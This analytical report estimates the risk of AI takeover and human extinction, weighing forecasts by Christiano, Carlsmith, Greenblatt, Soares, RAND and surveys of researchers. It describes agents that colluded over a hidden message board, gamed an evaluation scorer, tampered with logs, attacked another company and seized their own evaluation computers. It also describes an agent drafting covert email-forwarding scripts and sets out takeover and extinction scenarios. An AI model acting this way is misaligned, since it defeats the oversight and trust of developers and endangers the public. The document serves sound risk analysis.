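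*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a capable AI system could resist being switched off by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was the problem or the government was abusing its powers. That confusion would be a serious obstacle even if the AI had no weapons, because a shutdown needs many people to cooperate quickly.

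His best-known estimate is that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. That scenario is close to the definition of $R_0$. He hopes the real figure is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies. His proposals include slowing down now.

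According to Wiblin's transcript, Christiano also told the audience that there is no quantitative model that produces such a number and no set of similar past events to count. Someone else might say 10% or 90%. His estimate of even odds is a well-informed person's rough judgment.

His estimates for shorter periods seem to have risen, though his wording is too loose to say by how much. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae reports. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If takeover is 50% likely once superintelligence exists, the one-year risk at full speed is about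 17%. His numbers are therefore consistent with one another, though they could still be wrong.

### What the agents did in July 2026

The best evidence so far about the early premises comes from the Hugging Face incident. Some of the problems in OpenAI's security test were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), so only cheating could earn a good score on them.

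The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been sharing an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. The agents then spent days working on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

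The attack on another company was part of this effort. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described it as an attempt to steal the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

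This is strong evidence that AI systems can learn to pursue the measure. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the scorer fooled, yet the agents spent days working together to fool it. It is also some evidence that AI systems can seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found plenty of systems that exploited flawed measures, but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes. By the end of the July incident, the agents had taken over the computers that ran their own evaluation, which their developers meant to keep under their own control, for the sake of a score.

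These agents also cooperated. They divided up the work, and some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, stalled for a while, and then ran the experiment that would make it fail its own task. Such cooperation gives us less reason to rely on thousands of AI agents getting in each other's way, or on an isolated agent being able to do little harm.

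Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents mostly lacked a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely. Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than half of the way to a full takeover. It is hard to say what that fraction measures, though it can't be a probability. Half may be fair if systems that already chase scores this persistently could easily develop the two missing elements, but the agents may have been very far from a takeover if those elements require a different kind of goal that lasts beyond the test.

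The setting also made this behaviour more likely. The test asked agents skilled at hacking to hack, whereas an agent that does a firm's bookkeeping has less occasion to attack anyone. But METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training meant to help its models resist hidden hostile instructions caused this.

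Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that calling agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, though he finds some of the facts worrying, such as agents posing as the administrator of a German-language wiki. The argument survives his objection if one drops the word and says that training made certain behaviour more likely. His objection is stronger against claims about motives, for which the evidence is weak. OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, and what the agents did in that week is better established than why they did it. To search the records, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a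 short leash*.

OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It then moved to contain the agents, and people regained control, though the agents were not trying to resist correction. Christiano describes the harm from this and similar incidents as very small in scale.

### Carlsmith's six factors

Joe Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the argument. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021, estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070. It assigns a probability to each condition in a series, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

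| What has to happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
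| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He told a Harvard audience that year that an existential risk is the risk of an event that could destroy the whole potential of humanity's future. He thought permanent disempowerment would almost certainly count as such an event, so the last factor in his estimate is high.

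Society's ability to correct failures is reflected mainly in the 40% chance that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that people would contain the damage even after it had become enormous, because they could learn from earlier accidents, use other AI systems for defence, and shut down the systems responsible. The previous factor also reflects a little of this ability, since developers who see trouble in testing may decide not to release a system.

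His 60% also reflects his subject. He writes that he is less focused than some on a very rapid escalation in AI capabilities. An intelligence explosion would leave less time between the first serious failure and the last. Suppose that it cut the chance of correction from 60% to 20%. The factor rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the total doubles:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \approx 10.3\%.$$

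Nobody has measured the 0.8. But it shows how the sum responds to a belief about speed.

This total still isn't comparable with Christiano's coin flip, because it includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If a rapid transition is happening, the first two factors are close to 1. For the chance of a takeover, the last factor drops out as well. That leaves

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \approx 10\%,$$

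or about 21% with the correction factor at 0.8. Even if correction were certain to fail, the figure would be only 26%.

Greater pessimism about society isn't enough to raise Carlsmith's original estimate to 50%. Even with the correction factor at 0.8, the two factors before it would have to multiply to about 0.63 (for instance, 0.79 each), and Carlsmith's multiply to 0.26. Someone who accepts Christiano's figure therefore has to believe that dangerous systems are considerably more likely to appear than Carlsmith thought in 2021. The July incident is a reason to raise these factors, since it showed how hard it is to train out a preference for scores, but the damage it caused was far below a trillion dollars.

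### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and thought its method biased the estimate downward. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person breaks an event into many steps, avoids giving any step an extreme probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number, whatever the event is. If each of six probabilities is 10% too low in relative terms, their product is 47% too low.

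There is a subtler error as well. People may forget to update on the earlier steps. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. In the hard case, each of three steps towards a takeover has a 90% chance, and in the easy case each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step looks like 50%, which gives a product of 12.5%. The true answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^3) = 36.5\%.$$

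If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the later steps become much more likely, with conditional probabilities of 82% and 89%.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, when one could just as well list things that must go right for people to keep control. If six independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of working, there is only a 26% chance that all of them work.

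The reply is that multiplying the probabilities isn't itself a mistake. The product of correctly conditioned probabilities is exactly the probability of the whole sequence, as the 82% and 89% show, and a pessimist can put 95% in every row. The other list has its own fault, because people may survive the failure of one safeguard if another catches the problem. Carlsmith's table is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. It is much less reliable for producing a total, and anyone who uses it should ask whether they would accept that total if they had reached it directly. When Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10%, he changed the overall figure and didn't publish a new set of factors.

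### Why the risk could be much lower

One reason for optimism is that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and more capable models tend to better understand what people mean by a request. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that alignment was basically solved, in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a debate Shapira hosted. In his view, the training data constrain what a model can do, and human feedback works well on it. If alignment improves with capability, the most powerful systems would also be the safest.

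Pope's claim looks too strong after July 2026. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why agents tried to tamper with logs, and a system that understands people better can also fool them better. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Most agents do most tasks more or less as people ask, and cheating may come from a fault in certain kinds of training that developers can fix. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen. He also expects people to be able to read AI systems' thoughts for years to come. Current systems write out much of their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for plans to cheat. Such records helped the METR investigators afterwards, but they hadn't helped OpenAI stop the agents in time.

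David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher known as Davidad, has become more hopeful and now puts the chance of doom at 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, is also relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he suggested that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high, and that a system only somewhat smarter than people would still have to defeat armies, companies and governments that control most of the world's resources. Casper still supports a pause, and he fears that a few companies will use very powerful AI to enfeeble the public.

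If Casper is right about the ceiling, the argument that a misaligned system would succeed in taking over is much weaker. But a takeover may not require one vastly superior mind. Christiano's second lecture relies at least as much on numbers and speed, and a billion systems with only expert-level ability would have both.

The plan AI companies rely on most is to have AI do the alignment research. An intelligence explosion would then speed up alignment research along with the development of dangerous AI. If AI labour made all research ten times faster and alignment kept its share of the work, a solution would arrive as early, relative to the danger, as it would have without the explosion. Only the human part of the work would fall behind, which includes judging whether the research is any good, and that is harder than checking whether a program runs. An AI system that pursues high grades could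 produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. AI checkers can miss such errors, and the credulous analysis in the METR investigation was a mild example.

According to Reed (2026), Irving thinks that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence. Methods that rely on people checking the models' answers are most likely to fail at that point, with little warning if they had worked on weaker models.

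Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The chance that at least one works could be higher. Three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance of at least one success. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as the honesty of the AI systems doing the research, the chance could stay at 40%. Nobody knows how much the approaches' failures would overlap, which matters more here than the odds for any one approach.

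Other critics consider the whole argument untestable, because bad behaviour by an AI system would support it and good behaviour could mean that the system is waiting until it is stronger. Christiano described a further difficulty in his third lecture, saying that AI systems can become aware that people are testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

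Some of this asymmetry is legitimate. Suppose 30% of systems would turn on people once they were strong enough. The dangerous systems recognise most tests and pass 95% of the time, while harmless systems pass 99% of the time. A pass lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 30% to 29%, but a failure raises it to 68%. Failures are rare, so the average over both results, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 30%, as it should be.

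But the calculation only works if harmless systems rarely fail. If clumsy systems with no lasting goals fail just as often as dangerous ones, a failure also leaves the probability at 30%. The main dispute about the July attack is over how often harmless systems would fail in this way. People who see the agents as early versions of something that would seize power think harmless systems would almost never do it. Sceptics think any sufficiently persistent agent might do the same when given impossible problems and a weak scorer.

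Developers could test this before any takeover attempt. They could train agents not to cheat on one group of tasks, then see whether they cheat on very different tasks where the scorers are easy to fool and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would be too high if honesty carried over to the new tasks, and did so better in more capable models, but too low if the agents cheated less only on the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

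## Whether people would survive a takeover, and other routes to extinction

An AI system that had taken control would still have to do something about eight billion people, and killing them is only one possibility. The chance of extinction therefore depends on more than the chance of a takeover. Write $t$ for the probability of a takeover, $e$ for the probability that everyone dies if one happens, and $n$ for the probability that everyone dies some other way if it doesn't. Then

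$$P(\text{extinction}) = te + (1-t)n.$$

With invented numbers, a 30% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of extinction given takeover make a 15% risk of extinction by takeover. There is another 15% chance that people permanently lose control but some survive. If $n$, the chance of extinction given no takeover, is 2%, other routes add 1.4 percentage points to the extinction risk.

Evidence about $t$ often has no bearing on $e$. For example, the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can seize computers for the sake of a score, but not what such agents would do with people who could no longer stop them.

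### Why a takeover might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI system that was indifferent to people would not let them live, because the things they need to stay alive are also useful for other purposes.

Industrial growth could kill people as a side effect by overheating the planet. People use energy at roughly one six-thousandth of the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. If machines built more machines until industry had doubled 13 times, it would give off more heat than the planet absorbs from the Sun. Earth would become too hot for people well before that.

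People might also be a threat to a powerful AI system, because having built one they could build a rival. Soares argues in a note to *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting rid of people sounds much easier than watching them forever and stopping every attempt. This reason applies most to a system only slightly stronger than humanity. A vastly stronger system could ignore people, while one that depended on them to run its power stations would have to keep them alive for a while.

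### Why some or all people might live

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, accepts much of this but doubts that a takeover would usually kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025, he argues that the machines would give up very little by sparing people. The main loss would be a delay, probably under a month and very likely under a year, while they moved people into shelters or avoided wrecking the environment. For a system that plans to use resources far beyond Earth, the delay would probably forfeit less than a billionth of what it could eventually have.

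A very slight concern for people might therefore be enough, and training on human writing could leave an AI system with some. The system could also have a motive to keep people alive if it expected to meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Greenblatt also includes a stranger possibility, acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same.

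Slight concern might not work like this, however. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI system that compared the options one at a time would spare people only if it valued them more than the galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to give up a small share of resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This is true of people, but whether AI systems would resemble them in this respect is in dispute.

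In a reply to Greenblatt on social media, Soares says he expects any weak preference about humans to become distorted, so keeping the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. A child's wish for a pet can sometimes be met with a soft toy, and an AI system that wanted human approval might prefer to get it from something that needs fewer resources than humans do. Soares also thinks the trading story is too specific to be given a high probability. Many versions of it involve scanning people's brains and storing the copies, which most people would call death. But he and Greenblatt agree that a takeover would ruin humanity's future, and Soares compares the best case for any survivors to life as zoo animals.

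Human coups give weak evidence that people would survive an AI takeover. Greenblatt notes that coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population, and that restraint can help plotters keep their allies. Other commenters object that plotters want a population to rule, which an AI system wouldn't need. Greenblatt answers that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens. But those rulers still need soldiers and foreign customers, so the comparison is most useful for the early stages of a takeover, when an AI system might still need human help.

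### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He builds the estimate from three causes of death.

| Cause, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the machines' industry | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
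| Killing to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average |
| A motive to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |

The estimate for industry starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, perhaps because the systems are impatient, are racing one another, or never act on such a minor goal. Together, these figures give people about a 70% chance of being safe from this cause. He raises this to 75% because the motive might be strong, or the systems might not want to expand quickly.

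If the three chances of extinction apply one after another, the total is

$$1 - (0.85 \times 0.95 \times 0.96) \approx 22\%,$$

which he rounds up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which brings average deaths to about half. His definitions are slightly unusual. He counts it as death if an AI system changes someone's mind so thoroughly, without consent, that they effectively become another person. Extinction can also take up to 300 years.

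Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" and thought it a pity that the forum LessWrong promoted it. After more discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of all people to 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction to 25%. If the second figure refers to industrial growth alone, as the comparison with his earlier numbers suggests, the total chance of extinction becomes about 32%.

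The estimate depends heavily on trade. Greenblatt gives only a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spare them. He gives a 75% chance that trade would give the systems enough reason to do so, but only if they care about that kind of trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to his original 85%. If the conditions held only half the time, the chance would be 59%. He also accepts that the two motives are correlated, which lowers the figure further.

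In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects outcomes nearer the extremes. He thinks people would fight back once they saw the oceans heating up, so either they would win early or the AI system would exterminate them to end the resistance. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average. Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that the chance of billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%.

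Yudkowsky and Soares go further than all of them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that survival is possible but calls everyone's death "overwhelmingly more likely". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that a brilliant doctor might save them.

People who agree exactly about takeover can therefore disagree enormously about survival. Suppose they all put the chance of takeover at 30%:

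| Chance of extinction given takeover | Who might hold this view | Risk of extinction by takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Someone who thinks scattered survivors would nearly always last | 1.5% |
| 25% | Someone who accepts Greenblatt's original estimate | 7.5% |
| 50% | Someone who thinks the arguments balance | 15% |
| 95% | Someone close to Yudkowsky and Soares | 28.5% |

The last figure is 19 times the first, although all four people see the same danger of losing control. The lower figures are still worrying. If half of all people die in a takeover, as Greenblatt originally estimated, a 30% takeover risk means about 1.2 billion deaths on average. He thinks moderate disagreements about survival shouldn't change what anyone does. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but the claim that humanity's survival odds are poor depends on which row is correct.

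### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he says he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

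They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to reach everyone. A few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the population, and an illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000.

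RAND found engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them too. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But deliberate large-scale production of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave them nowhere to go. The AI system would have to hide this production from international monitors.

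An AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: an objective that included it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers each extinction scenario immensely difficult and says that none could happen by accident. He also thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI system with all four, perhaps without intending to.

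An AI system that had completed a takeover would have much of what RAND's hypothetical system lacks. It would already control factories and weapons, and might no longer need to hide or rely on people. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar argument and adds that a system in permanent control would have no need to hurry. People on remote islands and in mountain valleys are well protected against a single disaster, but less so against an opponent with centuries to find them. RAND's results are therefore better evidence about surprise attacks than about $e$, the chance of extinction once humans have lost control.

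Vermeer's remark about accidents also applies only to the scenarios he studied. If machines expanded their industry until Earth was uninhabitable, they would cause extinction without having it as an objective. Anyone who doubts this route has to doubt that machines would expand that far, or expect them to spare people while doing it.

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. RAND did not conclude that AI development should stop, and Vermeer thinks people value AI's benefits too much to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

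### From disaster to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, sets out the steps between a disaster and extinction. In their outline, a dangerous process has real-world effects, spreads widely, continues despite attempts to stop it and causes a catastrophe across civilisation. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what remains then fail. The steps may overlap, but each needs its own evidence, and an AI system's brilliance at a cognitive task is not evidence for any of the later ones.

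Blocking a step that one route to extinction requires makes that route less likely, but overall risk might fall much less if another route remains open. Several protections could also fail together, since preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A power grid, for instance, keeps both monitoring centres and hospitals running.

Their analysis covers AI systems with their own goals, human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers, but gives no probability of extinction. They compare the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of people's ability to control them, but warn that there is no agreed scale for either. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have enough margin.

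### Scientists who doubt the biological scenarios

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks that people who predict an AI-made plague underestimate how difficult the biology is. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making such a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions, where one mistake in the order or conditions can ruin everything. He argues that if it were easy, designing new drugs would be easy too. He also credits laws, police and controls on supplies with keeping chemical weapons rare, even though people can find information about them.

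Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a superintelligent system might trick a person into doing the physical work. Soares suggested that it could use an automated laboratory. Xing calls such appeals to unlimited intelligence "handwaving" and wants physical evidence for each link before governments make policy. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that the predictions contain too little detail to test.

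Their criticism is strong against anyone who treats a clever design as a finished weapon, but weaker as an estimate of what would happen after a takeover, when police and suppliers might no longer be able to refuse. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), a Sydney-based professor argues that an AI system trying to cover the planet with factories would run into planning rules, courts and protesters. These obstacles are reasons to think a takeover would be difficult, and so to lower $t$, but they protect people much less once it has succeeded.

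RAND's researchers likewise pictured humans carrying out a biological attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). They also judged that safeguards in nuclear command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. That could change if governments put AI into the decision chain, or if AI systems gained unauthorised access.

### Routes that need no takeover

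AI that obeys its users could still help them destroy one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists biological weapons, drone swarms and technologies nobody has yet imagined among the dangers of very fast progress. It also rejects the common view that everything will go well if developers solve alignment.

Weapons could spread faster than defences because AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. As an invented example, suppose a defence takes four months to design and eight to test, manufacture and distribute. If AI makes design ten times faster but changes nothing else, the total falls from 12 months to 8.4. A weapon that needed a year of design and almost nothing else would take about five weeks. Xing's objection applies here too, since many weapons also require slow physical work. But faster research favours attackers where they can skip tests that defenders have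 to perform.

A race to build superintelligence could also start a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage within months might attack while it still could. Leaders would also have less time for each crisis. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up century, there would have been more than one nuclear close call a year on average. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, such a war would be more likely to kill a very large number of people than to kill everyone, unless it also involved weapons that spread by themselves.

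A seizure of power by a small group is easier to survive, because the group would be human and would probably want at least some other people around. But the group could be much harder to remove than past dictators. Those dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, whereas AI systems might do the same jobs and obey every order. The systems could also keep enforcing the group's rules after its members had died. Such a seizure adds nothing to $t$, $e$ or $n$, although people could lose control of their future just as permanently.

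MacAskill and Moorhouse want to make such a seizure harder by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and by keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. But wider access also lets more people misuse it, so a measure that protects against a seizure by a small group could increase the danger from new weapons.

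## What experts' probabilities say, and what they assume about the response

When an expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, the figure usually includes the expert's guess about whether people will prevent it, so it is an estimate of $R$, the total risk. The case for recognition depends instead on the difference between $R_0$, the risk without a response, and $R_1$, the risk with one. Most published figures also cover futures without a rapid transition, which lowers them further.

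### Surveys of AI researchers

In 1973, the British computer scientist Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 colleagues. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey of 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people they invited took part. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe.

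AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. This version set no deadline and did not specify what governments or companies would do.

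AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median on the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift among those near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%.

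The answers also varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers were also divided over the pace of AI progress, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic if it were faster over the next five years and another 34% if it were slower.

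These figures combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so they don't give a separate probability of extinction. They are also old, since the respondents answered 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face. Few of the respondents worked at the leading companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for people to survey.

A more recent, though small, poll bears more directly on a rapid transition. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a system capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Someone could call a risk of 2% or of 60% "plausible", so these answers don't give probabilities. The 25 leading researchers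 interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how dangerous it would be.

### Superforecasters and specialists

Publishing papers about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that tests ways of making predictions, therefore ran a tournament in 2022 for both specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams for months and read one another's arguments. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

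Individual estimates differed far more than the medians did. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute then ran a longer discussion with fewer people, in which eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. They finished far apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, with a median of 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. They were much closer on the probability of a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, and about how much time people would have to correct mistakes.

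*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found something similar by using language models to extract optimists' and pessimists' arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and well-known sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have throughout history, while Yampolskiy thinks a failure of this kind allows no second attempt. LeCun is therefore already assuming a high $q$, the chance of an effective response, and he expects that response to come in the ordinary course of events, without any special alarm.

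Superforecasters have the better record, but it comes mostly from questions that could be settled within a few years, and nobody can build a record on extinction. Their low figures don't necessarily come from doubts about AI's abilities. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the median member of the public. These may not be the same superforecasters as in 2022, and some of the earlier group may have changed their minds.

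People who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so short-term results don't clearly favour either group. But many experts look too cautious on at least one question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, 14 years before that deadline if the proof holds up. One such event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but it weakens any argument for low risk that depends on slow progress.

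### Four 10 percents

Several prominent people gave probabilities in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collects most of these figures. The table adds an older one from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also works on models of the intelligence explosion.

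| Who | Event | Time span | Estimate | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | None |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Over 10% | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Civilisational catastrophe | None given | 10–25% | None |
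| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe caused by unaligned AI | A century from 2020 | About 10% | People will probably respond as the danger grows |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Everyone dies | None given | Near certainty; he rejects a percentage | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods |

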